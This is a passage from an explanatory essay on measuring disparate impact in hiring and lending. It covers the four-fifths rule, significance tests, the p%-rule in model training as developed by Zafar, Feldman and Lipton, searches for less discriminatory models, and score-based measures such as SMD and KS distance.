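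Suppose the better-off group has a selection rate of 50%. With 50 people in each group, the other group's rate has to fall to about 30%, a ratio of 0.60, before the difference is statistically significant. With 200 in each group, the ratio only has to fall to about 0.80, which is nearly the same threshold as the four-fifths rule. With 10,000 in each group a ratio of 0.97 is significant, and with a million a ratio of 0.997 is. If the better-off group's rate is 10%, the two thresholds coincide at about 1,600 people in each group. The four-fifths rule is stricter than the significance test when the groups are smaller than the size at which the thresholds coincide, and less strict when they are larger.

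Public employers regularly have samples this large. New York City's 2007 firefighter exam had about 22,000 candidates, according to the federal trial court in *United States of America v. City of New York*. Califano and Kappelman report that on a later exam, minority candidates passed at rates very close to the white rate, but the differences exceeded two standard deviations for every group except women. On a popular hiring platform, differences this small could become statistically significant within days.

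Meier and colleagues also object that the calculation assumes roughly independent random draws, which hiring seldom involves. In one of their examples, 40 of 100 people in one group succeed and 60 of 100 in the other, a difference of 2.8 standard errors. But if the people come in clusters of four who always succeed or fail together, there are only 25 independent results per group, and the difference falls to 1.4 standard errors, which is no longer significant. Automated hiring probably has this problem, since one person may apply for dozens of jobs through the same system and receive a similar score each time. An auditor who counts every application as a separate person will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

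### Requiring both tests

One compromise is to find adverse impact only when the ratio is below four-fifths and the difference is statistically significant. Meier and colleagues favour this. They report that California's original regulation required both, but that significance tests came to play a much smaller part because enforcement officers had trouble carrying them out in the field. They interpret the federal rule as requiring both too, which goes further than section 4(D), which uses significance only in its exceptions.

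Five cases that Meier and colleagues discuss show what difference the requirement makes. The last column applies the formula for the confidence interval, and a difference is significant if the interval excludes 1:

| Case | Lower group selected | Higher group selected | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Connecticut v. Teal* | 26 of 48 | 206 of 259 | 0.68 | 0.52–0.89 |
| *Cormier v. P.P.G. Industries* | 24 of 1,050 | 86 of 2,499 | 0.66 | 0.42–1.04 |
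| *Reynolds v. Sheet Metal Workers* | 14 of 44 | 41 of 80 | 0.62 | 0.38–1.01 |
| *Jackson v. Nassau County* | 40 of 55 | 99 of 113 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.99 |
| *Moore v. Southwestern Bell* | 248 of 277 | 453 of 469 | 0.93 | 0.89–0.97 |

Only *Teal* fails both the ratio test and the significance test. *Cormier* and *Reynolds* fail only the ratio test, and *Jackson* and *Moore* fail only the significance test. The result in *Cormier* is not statistically significant, even with more than 3,500 applicants, because the company hired so few of them.

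*Reynolds* shows the weakness of requiring both a low ratio and statistical significance. The union's training programme accepted Black applicants at 62% of the rate for other applicants, but the difference narrowly missed the usual significance level. The judge worried about the exact cut-off but decided that such precision wasn't essential, and also relied on other evidence. If both tests had been required, the case would have failed because of one or two admission decisions.

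In *Moore*, the gap in a promotion test was 3.9 standard errors, but the trial court did not consider it substantial and the appeals court agreed. That seems sensible judging by the ratio of pass rates, which was about 0.93. However, 10.5% of the Black clerks failed, compared with 3.4% of the white clerks. A rule that required both statistical significance and a large ratio of failure rates would have flagged the test, so "practical significance" still depends on whether the employer counts passes or failures.

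The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), the Labor Department agency that checks federal contractors for discrimination, adopted the combined approach in 2020. Its rule generally required statistical evidence, practical significance and non-statistical evidence before the agency issued a preliminary finding. A disparity counted as statistically significant if it reached two standard deviations or had a probability below 5%, according to Proskauer's *OFCCP new rule on procedures for resolving alleged findings of discrimination*. The agency measured practical significance with the impact ratio, according to Constangy's *OFCCP codifies procedures to resolve discrimination claims*. It expected the rule to direct its limited resources to stronger cases. In its *Comment to OFCCP*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 230 organisations,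 called the standards unnecessary, burdensome and confusing, and supported a March 2022 proposal to modify them.

Acting only when a system fails both tests is defensible for an agency that can pursue few cases, since it directs attention first to disparities that are both large and unlikely to be due to chance. But passing one of the tests is a poor reason to conclude that a system needs no attention. In small samples, hardly any system would fail both unless it excluded one group entirely. In large samples, an employer could keep a ratio of 0.85 indefinitely, however certain the disparity was, because the ratio is above four-fifths. With 10,000 applicants in each group and a 50% selection rate in the advantaged group, a ratio of 0.85 means that 750 fewer people are selected from the disadvantaged group.

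A company checking its own model can judge the size of the gap separately from whether it has enough data. If the ratio's confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1.3, the company needs more data. An interval from 0.84 to 0.86 is already precise enough that the company should look for the cause of the gap instead. California's officers had good reason to leave out the statistics in the 1970s, but a spreadsheet can now calculate the interval from the same four counts as the ratio.

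## How does the p%-rule turn the threshold into a requirement for training a model?

An employer can calculate a model's disparate impact ratio only after it has made some decisions, and by then the model may be expensive to change. Machine-learning researchers have looked for ways to control the ratio earlier. Feldman and colleagues alter the data before training. In a 2017 conference paper, Zafar and colleagues instead alter the training itself, aiming to satisfy the p%-rule.

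### Guessing the group from the decision

Feldman and colleagues imagine an auditor who can't see an employer's hiring algorithm and has to check it using only the applicants' data. If the auditor can't work out an applicant's sex from the other features, an algorithm that uses only those features can't select men and women at very different rates.

To make this exact, they measure Bob's guesses by the balanced error rate (BER), the average of his error rate for women and his error rate for men. The BER is 0 if every guess is right and 1/2 if he guesses by tossing a coin. It is also 1/2 if he always guesses "man", however many of the applicants are men, because he is then wrong about every woman and right about every man.

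Now suppose a hiring rule has a ratio of 0.8 or less. Bob can turn it into a way of guessing sex, by assuming that everyone it selects is a man and everyone it rejects is a woman. Let $\beta$ be the women's selection rate and $r$ the men's. Bob is wrong about a share $\beta$ of the women and a share $1-r$ of the men, so

$$\text{BER} = \frac{\beta + (1 - r)}{2}$$

A ratio of 0.8 or less means that $r$ is at least $\beta/0.8$, or $1.25\beta$. Substituting this gives

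$$\text{BER} \le \frac{1 + \beta - 1.25\beta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}$$

If the rule selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is exactly 0.8 and Bob's BER is 0.45. For the delivery company's lifting test, which 40% of women and 80% of men pass, his BER is 0.3.

Bob can also run the argument in reverse. He trains the best predictor of sex that he can from the applicants' features. If the best possible predictor has a BER above $1/2 - \beta/8$, then every rule based on those features that selects women at a rate of $\beta$ or more has a ratio above 0.8. Bob can then certify the data without knowing anything about the algorithm.

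Failing the test proves much less than passing it. If Bob can predict sex well, some rule has a low ratio, such as hiring everyone his predictor labels a man, but the employer may be using a different rule. The certificate also depends on Bob's skill, since a poor predictor would make unsafe data look safe. The certificate is hard to obtain when the employer selects few people. If the selection rate for women is 4%, the threshold is 0.495, so Bob would have to show that no predictor does even slightly better than a coin toss.

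### Repairing the features

Feldman and colleagues propose repairing data that fails Bob's test by replacing each person's value on a feature with one that depends only on the person's rank within their own group. In their invented example, women's scores on a college entrance test average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so they have the same rank. The repair gives both of them 625, halfway between the two scores.

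In general, let $F_z(v)$ be the share of group $z$ with a value of $v$ or less. A member of group $z$ with the value $v$ has rank $u = F_z(v)$, and the repaired value is the median, across all groups $g$, of the values at that rank:

$$\bar{v} = \operatorname{median}_g \, F_g^{-1}(u)$$

After the repair, the feature has the same distribution in every group and no longer helps to predict group membership. People keep their rank within their group. A developer can also move each value only part of the way. Moving each value halfway would give the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5.

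Repairing the data made predictions less useful, by an amount that varied a great deal between the data sets tested. Usefulness was measured as 1 minus the balanced error rate in predicting the outcome, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. On the Adult data set, which researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, a full repair by sex lowered usefulness from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, a full repair by age group lowered it from about 72% to 50%, making the model useless for lending.

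The guarantee covers one feature at a time, and combinations of features can still reveal a person's group. Suppose two test scores each have the same distribution among men and women, but men who do well on one test also do well on the other, while women who do well on one do badly on the other. The repair would leave both scores unchanged, and a model could distinguish men from women by comparing the two scores.

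The legal difficulty is more serious. To repair a new applicant's score, the employer has to know the applicant's group and adjust the score accordingly. For an employment test, this closely resembles the adjustment by race or sex that Title VII prohibits. Feldman and colleagues point out that the repair can use groups other than the protected ones. For example, Texas ranks students within each high school and admits the top tenth of every class to its state university, and the school a student attends correlates with race.

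### The p%-rule and why it is hard to optimise

Zafar and colleagues wanted a single model that applies the same rule to everyone and does not need to know an applicant's group. They write the p%-rule as

$$\min\left(\frac{P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=1)}{P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=0)},\ \frac{P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=0)}{P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=1)}\right) \ge \frac{p}{100}$$

Taking the smaller of the two ratios protects whichever group does worse. The developer chooses $p$. A value of 80 gives a symmetric version of the four-fifths rule, and 100 requires demographic parity. Federal agencies used the four-fifths threshold to decide which employers to examine more closely, whereas the p%-rule makes the threshold a condition that the finished model must meet.

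These models draw a boundary between favourable and unfavourable decisions. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each of a person's features by a weight and adds up the results, and the decision is favourable if the total is zero or more. Zafar and colleagues write $\theta$ for the weights and $d_\theta(x)$ for a person's signed distance from the boundary, which is positive on the favourable side. Training finds the weights that minimise a loss, $L(\theta)$, which grows as the model's predictions depart from the labels.

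It is difficult to minimise the loss while rejecting any weights that break the p%-rule, because selection rates depend only on which side of the boundary people are on. A small change in the weights usually moves nobody across, so the ratio stays the same until somebody crosses, and then it jumps. Training algorithms mostly work by calculating how a small change in the weights would affect the result, which gives them no direction where the ratio is flat. The rule is also non-convex, which means roughly that an algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than everything near it but much worse than the best one.

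### Covariance as a substitute

Zafar and colleagues therefore replace the ratio with the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary:

$$\text{Cov} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})\,d_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $\bar{z}$ is the share of them with $z=1$. The covariance is positive if people in that group tend to be further towards the favourable side than everyone else. It changes smoothly with the weights, and limiting it keeps the training problem convex, so standard software can find the best solution.

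They use it in two training problems. In one, the developer sets a limit $c$ on the covariance and looks for the most accurate model within it:

$$\text{minimise } L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -c \le \text{Cov} \le c$$

Lowering $c$ towards zero should raise the ratio and will usually make the model less accurate. In the other, the developer decides how much loss is acceptable and looks for the smallest covariance:

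$$\text{minimise } |\text{Cov}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) \le (1+\gamma)\,L(\theta^*)$$

$L(\theta^*)$ is the loss of the best model trained with no fairness limit, and $\gamma$ is the extra loss the developer will accept, as a fraction of $L(\theta^*)$, so a $\gamma$ of 0.05 allows 5% more. Zafar and colleagues suggest that setting $\gamma$ to zero gives as much fairness as possible without increasing the loss. But a logistic regression normally has only one set of weights with the lowest loss, so a $\gamma$ of zero normally just returns the original model.

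They present the second problem as a version of the business necessity defence. The problem reflects the idea that an employer should cause no more disparity than its needs require. But it doesn't establish what those needs are, because the loss measures how well the model's predictions match the labels. If the labels record biased decisions by past managers, the accuracy limit requires the new model to reproduce most of those decisions.

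One version of the second problem sets a separate loss limit for each person. A developer can use it to make sure that the new model still accepts particular people whom the original model accepted.

### What the experiments found

Zafar and colleagues first generated 4,000 artificial people, each with two features, a group and a label. They made two data sets, with a weaker and a stronger link between group and label, and trained logistic regressions with progressively tighter limits on the covariance:

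| Link between group and label | No limit | Looser limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | accuracy 0.87, p% 45 | accuracy 0.82, p% 70 | accuracy 0.74, p% 98 |
| Stronger | accuracy 0.87, p% 24 | accuracy 0.71, p% 62 | accuracy 0.60, p% 99 |

About half the labels are positive, so guessing at random would give an accuracy of 0.5. With the stronger link, making the selection rates nearly equal removed most of the model's accuracy gain over guessing. The experiments also tested a guarantee that nobody in the better-off group would lose a favourable decision. The model could then equalise the rates only by accepting many more people from the other group, and with the stronger link its accuracy fell to 0.53 at a p% of 99.

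In the more realistic Adult data, 1,669 of the 14,695 women (11.4%) and 9,539 of the 30,527 men (31.2%) earn more than $50,000. The ratio of these rates is 36%, so a model that predicted every income correctly would fail the p%-rule for any $p$ above 36.

This also limits the accuracy of any model that meets the rule. The way to raise the ratio from 36% to 80% with the fewest errors is to predict every man's income correctly and wrongly predict a high income for another 2,005 women. Those women are 4.4% of the people in the data, so no model can be more than 95.6% accurate and satisfy the rule with a $p$ of 80. Real models are well below that limit. In their longer 2019 paper, Zafar and colleagues report that an ordinary logistic regression was 84.6% accurate and predicted a high income for 8% of women and 26% of men. Its ratio of 31% was a little lower than the labels' 36%.

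Tightening the covariance limit made the models accept more women and fewer men, which brought the two acceptance rates close together. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as modest, but predicting a low income for everybody would be 75% accurate, so a loss of a few percentage points matters more than it seems to.

The method equalised the rates in a less attractive way on the second real data set, Bank, which covers 41,188 bank customers and records who signed up for a savings product. About 10% of customers aged 25 to 60 signed up, compared with 34% of younger and older customers. The unconstrained logistic regression predicted sign-ups for 6% and 25% of them respectively. The constrained models closed this gap by predicting fewer sign-ups among younger and older customers, without predicting any more in the middle group, because this reduced accuracy least. The p%-rule permits this,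 since lowering the higher rate improves the ratio just as raising the lower rate does. A bank that wants customers would probably prefer the version with individual guarantees, which predicted more sign-ups in both groups but was less accurate at the same ratio.

### Where the substitute fails

A developer who wants a $p$ of 80 cannot calculate which covariance limit will produce it. Zafar and colleagues observed in their data that lower covariance went with a higher p%, but they did not prove it. The developer has to try several limits and check the ratio each time.

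The covariance can be zero even when the selection rates differ widely. In an example from the 2019 paper, five of six women are just on the unfavourable side of the boundary, at −1, and the sixth is far onto the favourable side, at 5, so the women's average distance is zero. Ten men, five on each side, also average zero. The covariance is therefore zero, but the selection rates are 17% for women and 50% for men, a ratio of 0.33.

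Equal selection rates do not guarantee a low covariance either, although Zafar and colleagues say they do in large samples. If half of each group is on the favourable side of the boundary but the selected men are much further from it than the selected women, the rates are equal but the covariance isn't zero. A limit on covariance would then force the developer to reduce a gap in distance that doesn't affect anyone's decision.

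Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, show why this happens. If $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the sizes of the two groups, then

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{N_0 N_1}{N^2}\,\left(\bar{d}_1 - \bar{d}_0\right)$$

where $\bar{d}_1$ and $\bar{d}_0$ are the groups' average distances. Limiting the covariance is the same as limiting the gap between average scores, and an average can hide a lot about how many people are above zero.

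Their own method stays closer to the selection rate. A decision is a step: 0 below the boundary and 1 above it. They replace the step with a steep, smooth curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. An exceptionally high score now counts as roughly 1, the same as any other selection, so the woman at 5 could no longer cancel out the five at −1. If everyone's value on the curve is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, the average for each group is within 0.01 of its actual selection rate. They then require the smoothed rates, $\tilde{r}_1$ and $\tilde{r}_0$, to satisfy the rule directly:

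$$\frac{p}{100}\,\tilde{r}_1 \le \tilde{r}_0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{p}{100}\,\tilde{r}_0 \le \tilde{r}_1$$

When Khatti and colleagues used the sigmoid, a common S-shaped curve, at its ordinary steepness, the trained models fell well short of the requested ratio. Making the curve 50 times steeper brought the models almost to that ratio. On the Adult data, a small neural network met a $p$ of 80 with an accuracy of 81.4%. On a data set of law students, with race as the sensitive feature, a simpler model met the same $p$ with an accuracy of 90.1%. These figures are for the training data, but they report similar ones for new data.

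However, the training problem is no longer convex, so the software is not guaranteed to find the best model. This drawback seems worth accepting for a developer who has to meet a specific ratio, because a guaranteed best solution to a different problem is of little use to them.

Another common approach adds a penalty for unfairness to the loss instead of setting a firm limit. Khatti and colleagues tried this and found that the right penalty size was hard to predict. On the law-school data, a larger penalty did not always produce a fairer model. A firm limit also lets the developer state the requirement in the same terms a regulator would use.

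### Treatment by proxy

The covariance method uses group membership to train the model but not when the model makes decisions. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue that withholding group membership from the decisions achieves less than it appears to.

Lipton and colleagues start with an extreme case in which the other features completely reveal a person's sex. A model can then infer sex and apply different rules to men and women. Although it never formally uses sex as an input, in substance it does exactly what a model with access to sex would do, and Lipton and colleagues see no reason for the law to treat it more leniently.

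The other features usually reveal sex only in part, and then the method favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues demonstrate this with 2,000 artificial job applicants. The women have about 5 years of work experience on average and the men about 11. Past hiring depended only on experience, but the data also includes hair length, and the women have longer hair on average. A model trained with the covariance method nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old process would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience to have been hired before.

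If a developer deleted hair length, the model would have only experience to use, and with a single cut-off it could equalise the hiring rates only by hiring almost everyone or almost no one. The method needs features that differ between the groups, and it works best with those that strongly predict group membership but have little relevance to the job. Lipton and colleagues warn that this gives developers a reason to add such features.

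They found a milder version of the problem in real data from about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so they created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections before training. Although the other features revealed little about gender, the covariance method changed 43 acceptances in the test data to rejections, 5 of them for women. According to *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), such a model could favour fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over fields such as machine learning. A woman who applied to work in machine learning would then be at a disadvantage for having made the less typical choice.

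### Separate cut-offs

Lipton and colleagues propose using group membership openly, with a separate cut-off for each group. They prove that this is the most accurate way to satisfy the p%-rule. Suppose a college has to accept 40% of the men and 32% of the women. It will make the fewest mistakes if it accepts those with the highest estimated chance of success within each group, which means one cut-off for men and another for women. If a model that can't see gender selects anyone else, it must pass over a stronger candidate for a weaker one of the same gender. The proof assumes that the estimated chances are correct.

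To find the cut-offs, they start from the most accurate decisions and reverse those that improve the ratio most for each unit of accuracy lost. These are the decisions with the least certain predictions. In the admissions data, the unconstrained model had a p% of 71.4. The covariance method could not raise it above 77.6, but separate cut-offs reached 78.3 with the same accuracy, and about 100 with accuracy less than one percentage point lower.

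They repeated the comparison on five public data sets. The last column gives the p% that separate cut-offs achieved at the accuracy of the covariance method:

| Data set | Unconstrained: p% (accuracy) | Covariance method: p% (accuracy) | Separate cut-offs: p% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (from Adult) | 31 (0.85) | 29 (0.85) | 53 |
| Marketing | 82 (0.89) | 102 (0.89) | 100 |
| Credit | 88 (0.82) | 85 (0.74) | 100 |
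| Employee attrition | 65 (0.87) | 69 (0.86) | 100 |
| Customer attrition | 49 (0.80) | 84 (0.79) | 100 |

The covariance method's poor results on the Income and Credit data are probably not a fair measure of it. Zafar and colleagues got nearly equal rates on the Adult data with the same method, so the software may not have found a good solution here. Lipton and colleagues accept that such details depend on the implementation. Lipton and colleagues' general point doesn't depend on this table, and the experiments in Zafar and colleagues' 2019 paper support it. Separate cut-offs gave the best combination of accuracy and equality of the methods compared there. On the Adult data, these cut-offs reduced the difference between men's and women's rates to one percentage point, with an accuracy of 82.8%.

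The best reply to Lipton and colleagues is that Title VII bans separate cut-offs, so the method they prove optimal is the one an American employer is least able to use. They acknowledge that using group membership to train a model, but not to make decisions with it, fits the reasoning of *Ricci*, in which New Haven discarded the results of an exam that firefighters had already taken. A developer who considers the effect on each group while designing a model, and then applies it to everyone alike, is doing something closer to writing a fair exam in advance.

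In the 2019 paper, Zafar and colleagues also narrow their claim by defining disparate treatment as only the explicit use of a sensitive feature. The definition is reasonable, but in adopting it they concede much of the objection, since a model that rewards long hair would not count as disparate treatment.

The individual guarantees in their second training problem are a more practical answer. A developer could require the new model to accept every woman the original model would have accepted. This would protect the experienced short-haired women, at least in the training data. However, it would reduce accuracy somewhat and would not stop the model from favouring long-haired men over short-haired ones.

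### Choosing among equally accurate models

A developer may be able to raise the ratio without putting any fairness limit into the training, by choosing a different version of the model. Developers routinely train many versions, with different random starting points, features or settings, and several may be about equally accurate. Researchers call this model multiplicity. These versions can make different mistakes, so their ratios can differ too.

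Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each would do it well. Two models each hire 100 people:

| | Capable men hired | Other men hired | Capable women hired | Other women hired | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 15 | 35 | 5 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 1.00 |

If the company has both models and uses A, the disparity does not seem to serve any business need. In a disparate impact case, model B would be a less discriminatory alternative, and the company could lose for refusing to adopt it.

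*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives usually exist. Unless a company happens to have the model with the smallest disparity among those that perform equally well, there is another that performs as well with less disparity. Finding the least discriminatory model is difficult, but with some effort a company can almost certainly find one that is less discriminatory than its first.

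In the Adult data, a model with an accuracy of 84.6% is wrong about roughly 7,000 people, while a ratio of 80% requires only 2,005 errors. In principle, a model could therefore satisfy the rule without making more errors than the ordinary logistic regression. But using only the recorded features, a developer would have to find a model that distributes its errors so that the ratio reaches 80%, and that also works on people who were not in the data.

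Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, study both difficulties. They prove that finding a less discriminatory model at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They also argue that this worst case should rarely matter in practice. When they generated alternative models at random from real data sets, some had smaller disparities on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance. A company therefore could not easily defend itself by claiming that a search was impossible.

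A court has more difficulty judging an alternative model that somebody proposes after the company has used its own on real applicants. Anyone with the records can then compare selection rates, but accuracy is much harder to check, because a loan may take years to repay and nobody learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. The obvious solution is to test accuracy on the company's original data and disparity on the later applicants.

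Laufer and colleagues show that a worthless model can pass this test. The model looks up each person in the original data and gives the correct answer, and it accepts every later applicant. It appears to have perfect accuracy and no disparity. No court would be fooled by this model, but less obvious versions are hard to rule out because many ordinary models partly memorise their training data. Developers normally guard against this by testing a model on data they have set aside, but in a lawsuit both sides may already have seen all the data.

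They conclude that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will work. A court has to ask how well the alternative would probably perform on future applicants, and whether it is a reasonable model to have built. Simplicity is one sign of this, since simple models usually carry over better to new applicants than complicated ones.

A company that searches on its own initiative has a related problem. If it trains 100 models and keeps the one with the highest ratio, chance probably accounts for part of that ratio, especially if the test data contains few people from one group. The company should check the chosen model on data it did not use to make the choice.

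Lipton and colleagues' objection applies less to searching in this way than to training with a limit, because the training doesn't reward a model for using hair length, although a developer who tries enough models may find one that uses it. But multiplicity raises a different worry, which *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes as the other main theme in research on the subject. When equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, the decision about that person is to some extent arbitrary. In the example, model B rejects at least five capable men whom model A would hire, and although the company can explain why it preferred B, it can't tell those men that they were any less suited to the job.

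## What happens to the rule when a system gives scores instead of decisions?

The p%-rule compares selection rates, so it applies to a scoring system only after somebody has chosen a cut-off. If ten lenders use the same credit score with different cut-offs, the score has ten disparate impact ratios and may pass the rule at some lenders and fail it at others. Zafar and colleagues train models to satisfy the rule at a fixed cut-off, the decision boundary, and these models may break the rule if a user moves it.

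### One score gap, many ratios

Suppose a test produces bell-shaped (normal) scores with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups. The higher-scoring group averages 0 and the lower-scoring group −0.5. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, the ratio at a cut-off of $t$ is

$$\frac{1-\Phi(t+0.5)}{1-\Phi(t)}$$

| Cut-off | Higher group selected | Lower group selected | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
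|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points | 0.82 | 1.94 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 points | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.2 points | 0.42 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 points | 0.27 | 1.02 |

Every row uses the same test and the same people. An employer who uses this test passes the four-fifths rule only if the cut-off is below about −0.88, which means accepting more than 81% of the higher group.

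The ratio falls because the lower group becomes scarcer relative to the higher group as scores rise. If the groups are the same size, there are about 88 members of the lower group for every 100 of the higher group at a score of 0, 54 at a score of 1, 32 at 2, and 20 at 3. The ratio of selection rates is the average of these proportions over everyone in the higher group who is above the cut-off. Raising the cut-off removes the scores at which the lower group is best represented, so the average goes down.

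An employer with fewer jobs to fill than last year will therefore usually see the ratio fall, even with the same test and similar applicants. Comparing two employers' ratios also reveals little about whose test is fairer unless they select about the same share of applicants.

Something similar can happen in lending. Upstart, an online lending platform, uses a model to set an interest rate for each applicant, and its partner banks each set a maximum rate. An applicant whose rate is above every eligible bank's maximum gets no loan. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the model under an agreement with two advocacy groups. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), which describes its methods, the firm observed that a bank with a low maximum might reject more applicants and have larger disparities in approvals, while a bank with a high maximum might have smaller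 disparities in approvals but larger ones in interest rates.

The ratio does not always fall as the cut-off rises. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1.5. At a cut-off of −1, the group with the wider spread succeeds at 0.89 times the rate of the other group. At 0, half of each group succeeds, so the ratio is 1. At 2, the group with the narrower spread succeeds at only 0.25 times the rate of the other. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that demographic parity at one cut-off does not guarantee it at any other.

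### Checking every cut-off

The most direct way to extend the rule to scores is to calculate the ratio at every cut-off and plot the results. CRA's *What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023), a guide from an economic consulting firm, recommends such plots for credit scores, especially when a lender uses one score at several points in the application process. In its example, a lender using a cut-off of 600 would approve 50% of one group and 30% of the other, a ratio of 0.6. Some practitioners look more closely at ratios below 0.8 or 0.9, but according to the guide, financial regulators have set no threshold.

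A plot shows where the disparity is, but it does not give a developer a single number to aim for. One option is to require the worst ratio over a range of cut-offs, from $t_1$ to $t_2$, to meet the p%-rule:

$$\min_{t_1 \le t \le t_2}\ \min\left(\frac{r_a(t)}{r_b(t)},\ \frac{r_b(t)}{r_a(t)}\right) \ge \frac{p}{100}$$

Here $r_a(t)$ is the share of group $a$ that scores $t$ or more. In the example with a gap of 0.5, the lowest ratio for thresholds between −1 and 1 is 0.42.

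The range of cut-offs needs an upper limit. With two normal distributions of equal spread, any gap in averages drives the ratio towards zero as the cut-off rises. In real data, the ratio is zero at the highest cut-off, which selects only one person. Even at less extreme cut-offs, the ratio may be very uncertain. If 1,000 people from each group take the test, a cut-off of 2 selects about 23 from one group and 6 from the other, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.11 to 0.66. Taking the minimum ratio over many cut-offs also tends to pick out the one where chance most lowered one group's relative selection rate.

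A vendor that doesn't know what cut-offs its customers will choose should still prefer this requirement to the ordinary p%-rule, as long as the range covers only cut-offs that somebody might plausibly use. New York City's audit rule instead treats a score above the median as a selection.

### Comparing averages

Comparing the groups' average scores avoids choosing a cut-off. *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making* (2019) defines numerical predictions as free of disparate impact when the groups' averages are equal, because requiring the whole distributions to match would have made its models too hard to compute.

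The ratio of two groups' average scores, the obvious counterpart to the disparate impact ratio, depends on where the scale starts. Multiplying the test scores by 100 and adding 500 gives averages of 500 and 450, with a standard deviation of 100, and a ratio of 0.90. If the vendor then subtracts 300 points from everybody's score, the averages become 200 and 150 and the ratio falls to 0.75, but an employer who also lowers the cut-off by 300 points will select exactly the same people. A ratio of averages makes sense for salaries or loan amounts, where zero means none, but most scores have no natural zero.

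Lenders often use the standardised mean difference (SMD) instead. It is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by a standard deviation:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{s}_a - \bar{s}_b}{\sigma}$$

Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number leaves the SMD unchanged. Relman Colfax uses the standard deviation of the whole population for $\sigma$, which gives an SMD of 0.49 in the example if the groups are the same size. Using the standard deviation within each group gives 0.5. The firm recommends the ratio for approvals. It recommends the SMD when the outcome is a number, such as an interest rate or a credit limit, and when a lender combines the score with other factors to reach a decision.

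*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 people, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators, about how American lenders test for discrimination. The participants were familiar with both measures but reported no official instructions about which to use or what level should cause concern. One engineer said that a number from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would make the job easier. The paper notes that the Bureau has since finalised its removal of disparate impact from Regulation B, so such a number now seems unlikely.

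In the absence of an official level, some practitioners investigate an SMD above 0.3. Relman Colfax used that threshold for interest rates and a ratio of 0.90 for approvals, and reported that many lenders use both. But the two thresholds are equally strict at only one approval rate. The table assumes normal scores with the same spread in both groups:

| Cut-off | Higher group approved | Ratio if the gap is 0.3 standard deviations | Largest gap that passes the four-fifths rule |
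|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

If a lender approves about 84% of the higher-scoring group, a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.3 corresponds to a disparate impact ratio of 0.90. A lender that approves half of that group could have an SMD just below the level that gets flagged and a ratio of only 0.76.

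Relman Colfax's results for Upstart show that the choice between testing scores and testing decisions can matter. Black applicants had higher predicted default risks and interest rates than white applicants, but both gaps were below a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.30. The ratio for approvals was below 0.90, so the monitor looked for a less discriminatory model, which it would not have done if it had tested only the scores. The approval figures came from the partner bank with the most permissive limits, so the ratios at stricter banks may well have been lower.

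Equal averages also don't guarantee equal selection rates. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the SMD is zero, yet the ratio at a cut-off of 2 is 0.25. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) gives the same warning about continuous predictions. The covariance limit that Zafar and colleagues use in training has this weakness too.

### Demographic parity for scores

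To guarantee equal selection rates whatever the cut-off, the two groups must have the same distribution of scores. Fairlearn takes its definition from Agarwal, Dudík and Wu's *Fair Regression* (2019). A score $S$ satisfies demographic parity if, for every group $a$ and every value $z$,

$$P(S \ge z \mid A=a) = P(S \ge z)$$

Jiang and colleagues call this strong demographic parity. On a plot of the ratio against the cut-off, it would be a flat line at 1. Real scores almost never satisfy it exactly, so researchers measure how far apart the two distributions are.

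The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference between the groups' selection rates at any cut-off:

$$KS = \max_t\,|r_a(t) - r_b(t)|$$

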